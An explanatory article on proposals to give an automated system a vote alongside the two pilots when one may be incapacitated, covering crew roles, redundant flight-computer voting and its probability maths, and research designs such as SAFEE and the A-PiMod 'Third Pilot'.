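# An AI System as a Third Decision-Maker in the Cockpit When a Pilot May Be Incapacitated

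## How an airliner crew shares control, and what a third vote would add

A third voter in the cockpit is a proposed automated system that would vote alongside the captain and the first officer, so that two of the three could overrule control inputs that endanger the aircraft. It is modelled on redundant flight computers, which engineers install in groups so that the working ones can outvote a faulty one. The system is meant for cases where a pilot faints, flies badly without knowing it, or convulses against the controls. The most ambitious versions would also cover a pilot who means to crash. No certified airliner has such a system.

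### Who flies, who watches and who commands

Large airliners fly with at least two pilots, a captain and a first officer (the co-pilot). At any moment, one is the pilot flying, who controls the flight path by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who checks where the aircraft is and where it is heading, speaks up about deviations and usually handles the radio. Captains and first officers commonly swap these roles between flights. They can also swap mid-flight, with one pilot assigning the task and the other accepting it, both aloud. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked airlines to spell out the two roles because their manuals did not always define them clearly, AIN's *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles* (2015) reported.

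Monitoring takes effort, and crews sometimes fail at it. *ACT ARC Reco 16-4*, a paper by an FAA advisory committee, cites the crashes of Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447 in 2009 and Asiana 214 in 2013 as cases where the crew did not notice and respond to a critical change in the flight path.

The captain is normally the pilot in command, even when the first officer is flying. US law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" over its operation (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). Equal votes would therefore be new. Today, a disagreement between the captain and first officer does not end in a tie, because the pilot in command makes the final decision.

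### Ways a pilot can fail

*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), classifies incapacitation as total or partial and as obvious or subtle. For a machine that has to decide whose commands to follow, what the affected pilot does to the controls matters more than either distinction.

In passive incapacitation, the pilot stops acting, as in a simple faint. If the autopilot is on, the aircraft continues on its last settings, and the danger grows only as the flight begins to need decisions.

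In subtle incapacitation, the pilot looks able to fly but judges or acts poorly. *Medical Incapacitation*, guidance from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority, gives the example of a small stroke that affects only complex calculations. Lack of oxygen and extreme fatigue can have similar effects, and the pilot may be the last to notice. Airlines do not report partial incapacitation systematically, according to Rutten and colleagues, so there are no reliable figures for it.

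In active incapacitation, an impaired pilot makes harmful inputs without intending harm. The British investigation report *DHC-8-402 Dash 8, G-JECI* (AAIB, 2018) describes a Flybe turboprop flight in August 2017 on which the co-pilot had a seizure at 25,000 feet and pushed the rudder pedals hard enough to disconnect the autopilot. The captain, who was monitoring, took over and landed at Manchester. The senior cabin crew member moved the co-pilot's legs away from the controls. AeroInside's *Flybe DH8D near Manchester on Aug 5th 2017, first officer incapacitated* reports that his arms were too stiff to tuck inside the harness.

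Deliberate attacks, such as the flydubai attack of September 2026, differ from all of these in intent. That distinction is clear in law and medicine but much harder to see in what a pilot does at the controls. *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, by Driscoll, Roy and colleagues at Honeywell and NASA, points out that a seizure or dementia can produce actions that look, at least in part, exactly like a suicidal pilot's. It concludes that guarding against active incapacitation is not much easier than guarding against malice. That goes a little too far, because an attacker, unlike a convulsing pilot, can look for a control the system does not protect and try again if the first attempt fails.

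### What crews do now

Pilots detect incapacitation mainly by talking to each other. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, describes the method in *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of its medical manual. Under the "two communication" rule, a pilot should suspect subtle incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one if the aircraft is also straying significantly from its normal profile or procedure.

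Under Transport Canada's *Pilot Incapacitation*, the healthy pilot next announces "I have control", restrains the colleague as far as the immediate threat requires, climbs to or holds a safe altitude, and abandons any approach that has become unstable. The pilot then turns on the autopilot to reduce the workload and makes the emergency call. With help from the cabin crew if possible, the pilot slides the colleague's seat fully back and locks the shoulder harness to keep the body from falling onto the controls. After securing the colleague, the pilot explains the plan to air traffic control and prepares to land. The safety guide *In-flight Pilot Incapacitation* notes that the pilot now has more work and little or no backup on critical items.

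Sharing control between two pilots works well when one physically collapses. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* cites a 1984 airline study that staged more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations in simulators at critical moments. About 800 involved no other major failure, and only 1 in 400 of those ended in a simulated crash. ICAO's planning rule is more cautious, since simulator crews could see the test coming. It assumes that a tenth of flight time is critical and that one in a hundred incapacitations during that time causes a fatal accident. On these assumptions, a second pilot cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000 (1/10 × 1/100). If a pilot's chance of incapacitation is one in a million per hour, or about 1% a year, the added risk of a fatal accident is one in a billion per hour.

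These assumptions rest on the healthy pilot being able to take over. ICAO's manual acknowledges that training seems less effective against mental incapacitation. It singles out the pilot who is "mentally disoriented, mentally incapacitated or obstinate, while physically able and vocally responsive". Such a pilot answers both challenges and so passes the test. The manual calls the captain the most difficult case. Part of the difficulty is legal, because the first officer has to take the aircraft from the person who holds final authority over it. A third vote, if it helps a two-pilot crew at all, is more likely to help in these cases than when a pilot faints.

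### When two pilots command different things

Aircraft control has three main layers. The flight management system stores the route from departure to destination and sends guidance to the autopilot, which holds altitude, heading and speed. The autopilot sends commands to the flight controls, which set the aircraft's attitude by moving surfaces on the wings and tail. A pilot can intervene at each layer by typing a new route, turning an altitude knob or moving the stick.

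At the lowest layer two pilots can issue conflicting commands in the same second, and manufacturers have settled the conflict in different ways. Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces, have two independent sidesticks. Neither moves when the other does. If both pilots move their sticks, the computers add the two inputs and cap the total at what one stick could command, and a "DUAL INPUT" voice warning sounds, according to the manual that FlyByWire Simulations, a flight-simulator project, publishes. Write the captain's pitch input as *c* and the first officer's as *f*, each running from −1 (full nose-down) to +1 (full nose-up). The aircraft receives

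command = *c* + *f*, limited to the range −1 to +1.

Two full nose-up inputs give +1, and a full nose-up against a full nose-down gives 0. A full nose-up against a half nose-down gives +0.5, a command neither pilot gave. A patent text from the Canadian Intellectual Property Office (2014) describes the hazard that the pilots may make opposing inputs without realising it, because neither can feel the other's stick.

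Each stick has a priority button. A pilot who presses and holds it takes sole control, even if an incapacitated colleague is holding the other stick at full deflection. Holding the button longer locks out the other stick, after 30 seconds according to AviationPros' *Fly-by-wire Primer* and 40 according to other descriptions. But the last pilot to press and hold always has priority, so a confused or hostile pilot can also take control.

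Most Boeing airliners have control columns that move together, so each pilot feels what the other is doing. If the pilots push against each other, the one who applies more force prevails. Linked controls commonly include a breakout device that separates the two sides under enough force, in case one jams. Some newer aircraft have active sidesticks, which use motors to reproduce the same shared feel.

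When two pilots give conflicting commands through Airbus sidesticks, the one who most recently pressed the takeover button has control. With linked columns, the outcome depends largely on who pushes or pulls harder. Neither outcome depends on which command is safe, and a third vote would make safety part of the decision.

### What the computer would vote on

"Give the computer a vote" leaves open what the vote is about. There are at least four candidates, each with its own blind spot.

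| What the computer judges | A case it could catch | A case it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stick, column and pedal inputs | A pilot in a seizure holds full nose-down | A pilot dials a fatal altitude into the autopilot |
| The flight path | A steady descent towards high ground | A fuel cut-off, until the aircraft starts to sink |
| System settings | One pilot shuts off fuel to both engines | Misuse of any system that designers left unconnected |
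| A pilot's fitness | An unconscious pilot | A healthy pilot who means harm |

System settings are the hardest to cover. Driscoll and colleagues list fuel distribution, trim, landing gear, thrust reversers, de-icing and circuit breakers among the controls whose misuse has contributed to catastrophes. Freezing a disputed control doesn't always work, because the landing gear has to be up for fast flight and down for landing.

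A pilot's fitness to fly can change during a flight. The safety article *Pilot Incapacitation* describes an Airbus A330-900 flight from Martinique in January 2022 on which the captain seemed unconscious, then seemed normal. A doctor on board judged him fit to continue, but he deteriorated about two hours into the flight, and the first officer diverted. A computer that voted on fitness would have to keep reassessing the pilot and updating its vote.

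Designers must also choose how much power to give the computer's vote. The weakest vote is advice, where the computer warns that an input looks dangerous and leaves the crew to act. A stronger vote breaks ties, taking effect only when the two pilots command different things. The strongest is an override, where automation replaces or blocks a pilot's command without that pilot's consent. Under a strict two-out-of-three rule, the computer could override one pilot only with the other's support. But in ordinary flight the pilot monitoring makes no stick input, so designers have to decide whether the lack of input counts as agreement with the pilot flying, as an abstention, or as a sign that the pilot monitoring needs help.

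Even if the AI system's vote is only advisory, its effect depends on how the pilots respond to it. A pilot who always sides with the system no longer supplies an independent vote. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, or to miss problems because the system did not report them. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability.

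The system also needs a criterion for which inputs to vote down. Proposals often describe such inputs as "unstable". In engineering, a motion is unstable if a small disturbance grows over time. An unstable input is therefore one that, if held or repeated, would take the aircraft out of controlled flight and into a stall, a steepening bank or a growing oscillation. Software can look for signs of these in speed, attitude and rate of turn.

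An input can pass every test for stability and still kill everyone aboard. A descent of 3,500 feet a minute from 38,000 feet reaches sea level in about eleven minutes, and speed, pitch and bank can stay within their ordinary ranges throughout. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 set the autopilot to an altitude of 100 feet, and the aircraft flew smoothly into a mountainside. Stability tests could also reject a correct input, since a hard pull on the stick may be right when the ground is close. The system therefore also needs information about terrain, traffic, fuel and the crew's reasons for acting. The crew's reasons are the hardest of these for a computer to obtain.

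### The one-in-a-billion requirement

Under aviation rules, the worse a failure's consequences, the rarer it must be. The European rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1309, requires a catastrophic failure condition (broadly, one that could destroy the aircraft and kill most of those aboard) to be "extremely improbable" and never to result from a single failure. The accompanying guidance defines "extremely improbable" as on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 33 years to accumulate a billion hours. No test programme can show such a low rate by counting failures, so manufacturers rely on redundancy and analysis to argue that their designs meet it. ICAO's separate one-in-a-billion figure is a target for fatal accidents caused by illness.

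A third voter could miss an unfit pilot or act against a healthy one. Rutten and colleagues classify missed detection as a "major" failure in operations where one pilot flies alone in cruise while the other rests, which permits a rate of up to about one in 100,000 flight hours. Acting against a healthy pilot could be catastrophic close to the ground, so a system with the power to override would have to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement for this mistake. That the system is rarely needed would not justify a looser requirement. Driscoll and colleagues make this argument about equipment that would let ground crews take over an aircraft. It can be unavailable now and then because crews seldom need it, but it has to be on all the time, so it could do harm in any hour of any flight.

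The closest thing to a third voter that Rutten and colleagues found was a research design that compares pilots' inputs with the aircraft's situation and first advises, then warns, the crew. In November 2024 they described such systems as not yet in practical use, and no certification up to October 2026 appears to have changed that. Certified aircraft do have some related functions. Boeing has a monitor that displays a message when the crew has touched no switches for a set time. Some Airbus aircraft can start an emergency descent or follow a collision-avoidance instruction by themselves. Berendsen, a Boeing 747 captain, explains in *Single-pilot operations* that the Cirrus Vision Jet, a small private jet, can land itself after a passenger presses a button, though the pilot can cancel this with the autopilot button. The nearest thing to an override is envelope protection, flight-control software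 that limits commands that would take the aircraft outside a set range of attitude, speed or load. It applies the same limits to both pilots and never favors one pilot's commands over the other's.

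## How majority voting works, and what changes when two of the voters are people

No single flight-control computer is reliable enough to meet the one-in-a-billion standard. *Formal Specification and Verification of a Fault-Masking and Transient-Recovery Model* (Rushby, 1991), a report for NASA, says a single device can fail because of hidden manufacturing defects, ageing, power surges, lightning strikes or cosmic rays. A group of computers can meet the standard if they fail independently. If three computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 × (1/100,000)², or three in ten billion. To keep the failures independent, engineers give each computer, or channel, its own power supply and isolate it electrically and physically from the others.

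### Voting among three channels

The channels all do the same calculation, and a voting unit combines their results. For a yes-or-no signal, such as whether the landing gear is down, the unit uses two-out-of-three voting, passing on the answer that at least two channels share. For a continuous signal, such as the angle of a control surface, three healthy channels rarely produce identical numbers, so the unit uses mid-value selection, passing on the middle of the three values. *Median Value Analog Voting*, part of a manual for industrial controllers, calls the middle value the one most likely to be closest to the truth.

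Suppose three channels command pitch changes of +2, −15 and +1 degrees, where plus means nose-up. The middle value is +1. The average is −4, which is nose-down even though two of the three channels command nose-up. If the faulty channel had commanded −150, the average would have been −49, but the middle value would still have been +1. As long as only one channel is faulty, the middle value always lies within the range of the two healthy ones.

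When the channels are a captain, a first officer and an AI system, mid-value selection removes a −15 that comes from a first officer in a seizure, as the proposal intends. But it removes any outlier, including a correct one. Suppose only the captain sees another aircraft ahead and demands +15, while the first officer's stick is at rest and the AI system demands 0. The middle value is 0, so the other two outvote the captain and the aircraft flies on. The Airbus rule adds the two stick inputs, so the captain would have got the full +15. A stick at rest adds nothing to that sum, but mid-value selection counts it as a vote for no change.

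The rule also requires a single right answer. Suppose the captain wants to turn 20 degrees left to avoid a storm, the first officer wants to turn 20 degrees right, and the computer is holding the present heading. The middle value is the present heading, which leads into the storm. There is one true value when three sensors measure the same airspeed, but two pilots choosing an escape route may have several good options with a bad one in between.

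### Finding the failed channel

Correcting a fault by majority vote also hides the fault. If one of three channels fails unnoticed, a second failure can leave only one healthy channel and two bad ones. Voting units therefore compare the channels continuously and remove any that keeps disagreeing with the others.

AP, Babu and John (2025), in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection of a Control System*, built such a unit for aerospace sensors and used theorem-proving software to show that its code meets its requirements. The designer sets a noise threshold, δ. A healthy sensor reads within δ of the true value, so two healthy sensors can differ by up to 2δ. If any two sensors differ by more than that, at least one is faulty. A faulty sensor can still escape detection. For example, a sensor that reads 3δ too high looks healthy if the others read δ too high, because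 it differs from them by only 2δ. The unit also counts how many cycles in a row each sensor has looked doubtful. It can hold its last good output during a brief glitch, but it permanently isolates a sensor whose fault lasts beyond a set limit.

*An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Davis, 1987) describes designs tested for NASA in simulation. In one, the voting unit sampled four channels 20 times a second. It declared a channel failed if the channel's average difference from the others stayed above 4% of the signal's amplitude for 20 samples, or one second. The channel could rejoin the vote after staying within tolerance for two continuous seconds.

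The threshold must be tight enough to exclude bad data without removing healthy channels. Rushby describes how difficult this was on the AFTI-F16, an experimental fighter with three flight computers. The computers were not synchronised, so they read the sensors at slightly different moments and calculated different commands. Engineers had to accept differences of up to 15%, plus an allowance for how fast the signal was changing. Even so, on one test flight small differences in the inputs sent the computers down different branches of their software, and each classified the others as failed. The aircraft flew home on one digital channel, although no hardware had failed.

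Two healthy pilots can diverge in the same way. A captain may judge an approach just stable enough to continue, while the first officer judges it just unstable enough to abandon. Their assessments are nearly the same, but one wants to descend and the other to climb. A large gap between two pilots' commands is therefore weak evidence that either is unfit.

AP and colleagues also assume that the measured quantity changes only slightly from one cycle to the next. This is reasonable for airspeed or rate of turn. But a pilot's correct response to an emergency can be sudden, large and different from what the other voters are commanding, and a voting unit uses those same features to detect a fault.

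A system can identify a faulty channel by comparison only if most of its channels are healthy. AP and colleagues show this with four sensors, of which up to two may be faulty. If two give one reading and the other two give a very different one, logic cannot show which pair is right. To identify *f* faults by comparison alone, a system needs at least 2*f* + 1 channels, so it can identify one fault with three channels but none with two. Davis reaches the same limit in her mid-value design, where all confidence in the system is lost once the last two working channels drift apart.

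### How often a majority is right

The chance that a vote gives the right answer depends on how accurate the voters are. Let three voters choose between two options, one of them right, and let them err independently, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of being right. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p₁p₂p₃, or if exactly two are, which has probability

p₁p₂(1 − p₃) + p₁p₃(1 − p₂) + p₂p₃(1 − p₁).

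Adding the two cases gives

P(majority right) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

No cockpit trial has supplied values for these probabilities, so every accuracy figure in the rest of this section is illustrative. Let each pilot be right 99% of the time and the computer 95%. Then

P = 0.9801 + 0.9405 + 0.9405 − 2 × 0.931095 = 0.99891,

or 99.89%. A single pilot errs once in 100 decisions, and the majority errs about once in 900. The computer improves the result even though it is less accurate than either pilot.

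The improvement comes entirely from the decisions on which the pilots disagree. Both pilots are right 98.01% of the time, and exactly one is right 1.98% of the time. If the computer sides with the right pilot in 95% of those disagreements, it adds 1.88 percentage points to the 98.01%. If it did so only half the time, the total would be 99%, no better than one pilot deciding alone. Two good pilots probably disagree mostly about hard cases, which may be hard for the computer too. A developer would therefore have to measure the computer's accuracy on such cases, because its average over routine flying would probably be higher.

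### When all three err together

The most fragile assumption in this calculation is that the three voters err independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. Suppose that 0.5% of the time something misleads both pilots and the computer at once, such as ice blocking the probes that measure airspeed, and that they err independently the rest of the time. The majority is then right 0.995 × 0.99891 = 99.4% of the time, and its error rate rises from 0.11% to 0.61%. Even a computer that never erred except through the shared cause would raise the majority's accuracy only to 99.49%.

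Replication can't prevent common-cause failures that come from design errors. Rushby points out that a flaw in the hardware or software of identical computers is present in every channel, so all of them fail together. One remedy is to make the channels different. In *N-Version Software Demonstration for Digital Flight Controls*, done for the FAA, Mulcare and Barton (1987) had four programmers write separate versions of the same flight-control software. The versions ran side by side and voted on intermediate results, and if one strayed outside its limits, the voted value replaced its own. Yeh's patent application, *Methods and apparatus for implementing mid-value selection functions* (2007), also combines voting with dissimilar processing modules, using mid-value selection in a fly-by-wire system.

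Different versions of the software still share a specification, which tells every programmer what the software should do. Mulcare and Barton's programmers found several faults in theirs while coding, mostly incomplete or incorrect logic. If such a fault had gone unnoticed, all four versions could have contained it, and the faulty result would have passed the vote. The voting unit was also a potential single point of failure. Adding different voting units would have dealt with that, but Mulcare and Barton judged the extra complexity considerable and used single ones. They ran their demonstration on one computer and not in real time, so it shows how the method works but doesn't measure its reliability in flight.

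In a cockpit, training and procedures serve as the specification. If a procedure is wrong for the situation, two well-trained pilots will both make the same mistake by following it. An AI system trained to imitate pilots' recorded decisions could make that mistake too. A less accurate system might be more useful if it erred in different situations from the pilots.

*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example of how much the pattern of errors matters. In every decision, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and the other two are each right with the same high probability. If that probability is 90%, each voter is right 60% of the time overall, and the majority is right 81% of the time. With three independent voters of the same 60% accuracy, the majority would be right only 64.8% of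 the time. The example is artificial, but it shows that voters who seldom make the same mistake can do much better than independent ones.

### Two channels, and faults that look different to different observers

In engineering terms, a crew of two is a dual-redundant system. According to Driscoll and colleagues, when the two channels of such a system disagree, it can either accept one message arbitrarily or reject both. If it accepts one, it keeps working but may act on the bad message. This design favours availability, meaning that the system responds when needed. If it rejects both, it never acts on a single bad message, but it stops. This design favours integrity, meaning that whatever the system does is correct. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that a system needs at least three channels to provide both.

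When two pilots give conflicting commands, rejecting both is safe only if doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for an aircraft 200 feet above the runway. In a crew, the captain, as pilot in command, decides. That keeps the aircraft under control but leaves it vulnerable to the captain's mistakes, which a third voter would help guard against.

Three channels may still be too few if they have to coordinate with one another. Driscoll's *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance* defines a Byzantine fault as one that shows different symptoms to different observers and so makes them disagree. Tolerating one such fault requires at least four fault zones (parts of the system that fail separately) and three independent communication paths.

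An example shows why three zones are not enough. Computers A, B and C have to agree whether to climb. A is faulty and sends "climb" to B and "descend" to C. B and C then exchange what they received, so B has "climb" from A and a report from C that A sent "descend". B would have the same messages if A were working and C were misreporting, so it can't determine whether A or C is faulty. Adding a fourth computer, D, solves this. Suppose A sends "climb" to B and C and "descend" to D, and B, C and D exchange what they received. Each then has two copies of "climb" and one of "descend", so the majority in each is "climb".

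The fourth zone does not have to be another full computer. Loveless, an engineer at NASA, describes a design in which three computers joined by a redundant network are meant to survive one Byzantine fault. AP and colleagues leave Byzantine faults out of their design and assume the voting unit reads every sensor correctly.

Pilots can produce something much like a Byzantine fault. A mentally incapacitated captain, the hard case in ICAO's manual, might answer every challenge sensibly while flying steadily towards high ground. The first officer would judge the captain fit from those answers, while the computer's measurements would indicate otherwise. If the first officer then reports that the captain is fine, the computer can't determine whether the captain is impaired in a way that conversation doesn't reveal or the first officer has misjudged the situation. Sending all the evidence to a single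 arbiter would avoid these conflicting reports, but the flight would then depend on that arbiter, and designers would have to decide who it should be.

### What changes when the voters are people

Majority voting works well among flight computers because engineers keep them separate. Pilots work together, and good crews talk constantly. That helps them catch mistakes, but it also means their judgements aren't independent.

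The pilots also share instruments, weather reports, training and company procedures. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for the number of independent experts to which a correlated group is equivalent:

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where J is the number of experts and ρ the correlation between their errors. If three experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three are worth 1.5 independent experts. At 0.8 they are worth 1.15. The formula concerns experts who estimate a quantity, so it is only a rough guide to a yes-or-no vote.

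Influence between voters can harm a majority vote more than shared information can. The table applies the majority formula to four cases, assuming that fit pilots are right 99% of the time and the computer is right 95% of the time.

| How the voters behave | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All three judge independently | 99.89% |
| The first officer always copies the captain | 99% |
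| One pilot always follows the computer | 95% |
| One pilot is always wrong | 94.05% |

If the first officer always copies the captain, the captain has two of the three votes and the computer can never change the outcome. If one pilot always follows the computer, the other pilot is outvoted in the same way, which is worse than having either pilot fly alone. Complete deference is an extreme case, but automation bias pushes pilots towards following the computer. Whether a third vote improves safety therefore depends partly on when the pilots learn the computer's vote, because a pilot who sees it before deciding may follow it instead of making an independent judgement.

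In the table's last row, two-out-of-three voting blocks a pilot's harmful commands only when the other pilot and the computer are both right, which happens 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% of the time. That is far better than following the impaired pilot, but worse than giving the healthy pilot sole control, which would be right 99% of the time.

People can also abstain, so a voting unit needs a rule for missing votes. An unconscious pilot casts no vote, which leaves one pilot and one computer. The system is then dual-redundant again, with the same choice between availability and integrity. If the rule still required two matching votes, the computer could veto any command from the healthy pilot, and correct commands would get through only 94.05% of the time.

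### Weighing the votes

Giving better voters more weight avoids some of these problems. The group-decision literature has an exact result for a choice between two options. A voter who is right with probability *p* should have the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p)),

and the group should choose the option with the larger total. Shapley and Grofman give this rule for a choice between two options that are equally likely to be right, and Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, extend it.

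The formula follows from how strongly each vote supports a choice. Suppose a pilot who is right 99% of the time votes to climb. That vote is 99 times as likely if climbing is right as if it is wrong (0.99 / 0.01). For a computer that is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 19. When the voters judge independently, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. With natural logarithms, the weights are 4.60 for each pilot and 2.94 for the computer.

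With these numbers, weighting changes nothing as long as both pilots are fit, because any two voters still outweigh the third. The two pilots together (9.20) outweigh the computer, and either pilot with the computer (7.54) outweighs the other pilot. For three voters who are each right more than half the time, weighting can change the result only if one voter's weight exceeds the sum of the other two. In Shapley and Grofman's example, the members of a group are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best member should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule.

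Feld and Grofman observe that groups often need to know whether adding particular people will help or harm their decisions. Shapley and Grofman show that this depends on the voting rule. Suppose two members of a group of five are right 90% of the time and the other three are right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the group is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either strong member alone. If the votes are weighted so that the three weaker members decide only when the two strong members disagree, the group is right 92.7% of the time. With such weights, a cockpit computer less accurate than the pilots would also decide only when they disagree.

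### When one pilot is incapacitated

If the first officer and the computer know that the captain is incapacitated, and the captain's vote is right no more often than a coin toss, that vote has a weight of log(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero. The first officer's weight is 4.60 and the computer's is 2.94, so the first officer wins every disagreement and is right 99% of the time. The computer would have to be right more than 99% of the time to outvote the first officer.

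The computer can do more good earlier, when one pilot is impaired and the system hasn't identified which. If the impaired pilot is always wrong, three equal votes give the right answer 94.05% of the time. Knowing which pilot to disregard raises that to 99%, so a third voter helps mainly by identifying who is impaired.

When two pilots disagree and the computer sides with one, it is in effect already judging which of them to trust, and in this example it is right 95% of the time. A separate system that assessed the pilots' fitness would improve on the plain vote only if it picked the healthy pilot more than 95% of the time. In studies, existing methods of detecting incapacitation fall far short of that.

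The captain's vote loses weight even when impairment is only a possibility. Suppose the captain is right 99% of the time when fit and 50% when impaired. If the chance of impairment is 10%, the captain's overall accuracy is 94.1%, and the weight of the captain's vote falls from 4.60 to 2.77. The captain and the computer together still outweigh the first officer. Above about a 31% chance of impairment, they no longer do, and the first officer should decide alone. A detector that can only report a suspicion could therefore be useful, provided the probability it reports is accurate.

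A pilot who is wrong more often than right would get a negative weight, so their votes would count for the opposite choice. This works only when there are two options. If a convulsing or hostile pilot pushes fully nose-down, pulling fully nose-up may be just as dangerous, so the sensible weight for that pilot is zero.

The conclusion that a healthy pilot should always prevail over the computer depends on several conditions. Nitzan and Paroush assume that every voter votes, that voters err independently, and that each is equally accurate whichever option is right. To set the weights, the group must also know how accurate each voter is. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984) suggests that researchers may have assumed independence because modelling every kind of dependence looked hopelessly complex. Shapley and Grofman offer an approximation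 that treats voters who influence one another as a bloc and weights the bloc as one voter, based on the bloc's accuracy. A captain and a first officer who always agreed would then share a single weight of 4.60.

The simple weights also assume that both options are equally likely to be right and that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In a cockpit neither is usually true, and Nitzan and Paroush add a term for each. Suppose the question is whether to pull up because of high ground. The danger is real once in 1,000 such moments, and ignoring a real danger is 10,000 times as harmful as climbing unnecessarily. The rarity of the danger contributes log(1/999), or −6.91, and the difference in harm adds log(10,000), or +9.21, for a net +2.30 in favour of pulling up. If the healthy pilot votes to continue (−4.60) and the computer votes to pull up (+2.94), the total is about +0.6, and the aircraft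 should pull up. If both vote to continue, the total is about −5.2, and it should continue.

In this case the computer's vote should prevail over that of a healthy and more accurate pilot. The example supports giving a computer authority over a few specific dangers where a needless intervention, such as a climb in clear air, does little harm. It gives much less support for letting the computer vote on everything the pilots do, because a needless intervention close to the runway can do as much harm as the mistake it was meant to prevent.

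## Proposed designs and the question of final authority

A majority vote needs a mechanism to count the votes and act on the result. Most of the systems that engineers have proposed for taking control of an aircraft from its pilots do not count votes. If a sensor or computer indicates, or someone on the ground decides, that the crew is unfit or under threat, the system takes over.

### Autopilots that shut the cockpit out

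In 2006 Boeing received a US patent, *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel of a vehicle*, for an anti-hijacking autopilot that nobody on board could switch off. Cameron, Krothapalli and colleagues (2004) argue in the European application of the same title that an attacker can get past locked doors and armed guards by threatening people until a pilot opens the door or a guard stands aside. If no one aboard can fly the aircraft, the attacker gains nothing from such threats.

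The pilots can start the system with a switch, a sensor can start it when someone tries to force the cockpit door, or an organisation on the ground can start it by radio or satellite. FlightGlobal, a trade publication, noted that a government agency such as the CIA could be one of these organisations. The onboard processor then disconnects the cockpit controls and draws power from a supply that nobody on board can reach. The aircraft follows stored commands or commands from the ground to fly to one of several preset landing sites, away from populated areas, and land automatically.

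Any one of the three triggers is enough to lock out the crew. If each fired falsely once in a million flight hours, the system would lock out a healthy crew about three times in a million hours. Requiring two independent triggers to fire in the same hour would reduce that to about three times in a trillion hours (3 × (1/1,000,000)²), but the system would then miss any attack that set off only one trigger.

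The design is poorly suited to pilot incapacitation. A pilot who intends harm is already in the cockpit and does not have to force the door. The system also locks out both pilots, even though a healthy pilot is the most accurate voter left when the other is impaired.

SAFEE, a European Union project on aircraft security, left more power with the captain. Its 32 partners worked from 2004 to 2008 on sensors to detect intruders, dangerous goods and suspicious behaviour on board. A threat-assessment system combined the sensor data with crew reports and information from the aircraft. According to *Managing threats to aircraft safety*, from the EU's research information service CORDIS, this system could request an emergency system for avoiding terrain and obstacles, and a function that would fly the aircraft back and land it.

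The SAFEE project's *SAFEE Final Publishable Report* (2010) calls the commander the most important decision-maker on the aircraft. Others may decide on their own only in certain conditions, such as when time is short or someone is incapacitated. Someone or something therefore has to establish that the exception applies, which is easy when the captain has fainted but hard when the captain is confused and insists on being well. The project partners tested parts of the system in a cabin mock-up and a cockpit simulator but restricted access to the detailed results for security reasons.

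A successor project, SOFIA, developed the automatic return. Its system disables the cockpit controls, creates a new flight plan to a secure airport and lands the aircraft there. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* concludes that Europe would need a ground authority to take legal responsibility for the decisions, track the flight plan and coordinate with airports and air traffic control.

### Taking over from a pilot who is ill

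The later patent *Method and System for Automatic Aircraft Control in Case of Pilot Incapacity* (2021) deals directly with illness. It describes a system that uses a sensor to detect an event affecting the pilot's capacity, determines whether the event justifies a takeover, and, if so, takes control and lands the aircraft without the pilot's help. The patent's classification codes include measurements of blood pressure and pulse.

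Landing is the most mature of these steps, since Emergency Autoland already lands some small aircraft. Deciding whether a takeover is justified is much harder. The patent's abstract does not specify who makes that decision when there is a second, healthy pilot in the cockpit, or whether a pilot who recovers can cancel the takeover. If the second pilot had to confirm the takeover, the design would be close to a two-out-of-three vote, because the computer could take over from one pilot only with the other's agreement.

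### The "Third Pilot"

The proposal that sounds most like a third voter came from A-PiMod, an EU-funded project that ran from 2013 to 2016. *Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot* (Cahill, Callari and colleagues, 2018) describes a software team member that works with the pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and the existing automation.

The software splits the work into three levels. At the mission level, the team decides what the flight should do, such as divert to the nearest airport. At the cockpit level, it turns that decision into tasks. At the agent level, it divides the tasks between the pilots and the automation, according to how busy and alert the pilots seem. Eye tracking, head position and gestures provide evidence of the pilots' state.

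The crew and a software module share each function, such as assessing risk. Either can do the job alone, or the module can propose an assessment that the crew accepts or rejects. The crew must also approve any change in who does what. Pilots can therefore overrule the software, except in critical situations such as incapacitation, when it may take charge. Cahill and colleagues expect the software mostly to monitor and support the crew, and to override them less often.

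This arrangement involves no voting. The crew decides while it is fit, and the software decides once the monitoring technology indicates incapacitation. The difficulty lies in determining when to switch. Cahill and colleagues note that a pilot who blinks a lot and looks away from the expected part of a display may be dangerously tired or may simply know the route well. They suggest that the software should also take into account how familiar the crew is with the route and how many days the pilots have already worked.

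The evaluation consisted of more than 20 sessions with aviation specialists and two rounds of simulator trials, with eight and twelve participants. All 19 participants asked about the Air France 447 accident believed the system would have played a significant role in preventing it. The researchers also estimated that the concept could cut the probability of fatal accidents by 43%, based on judgments by pilots and other experts of how it would change the likelihood of events in a risk model with 425 basic events.

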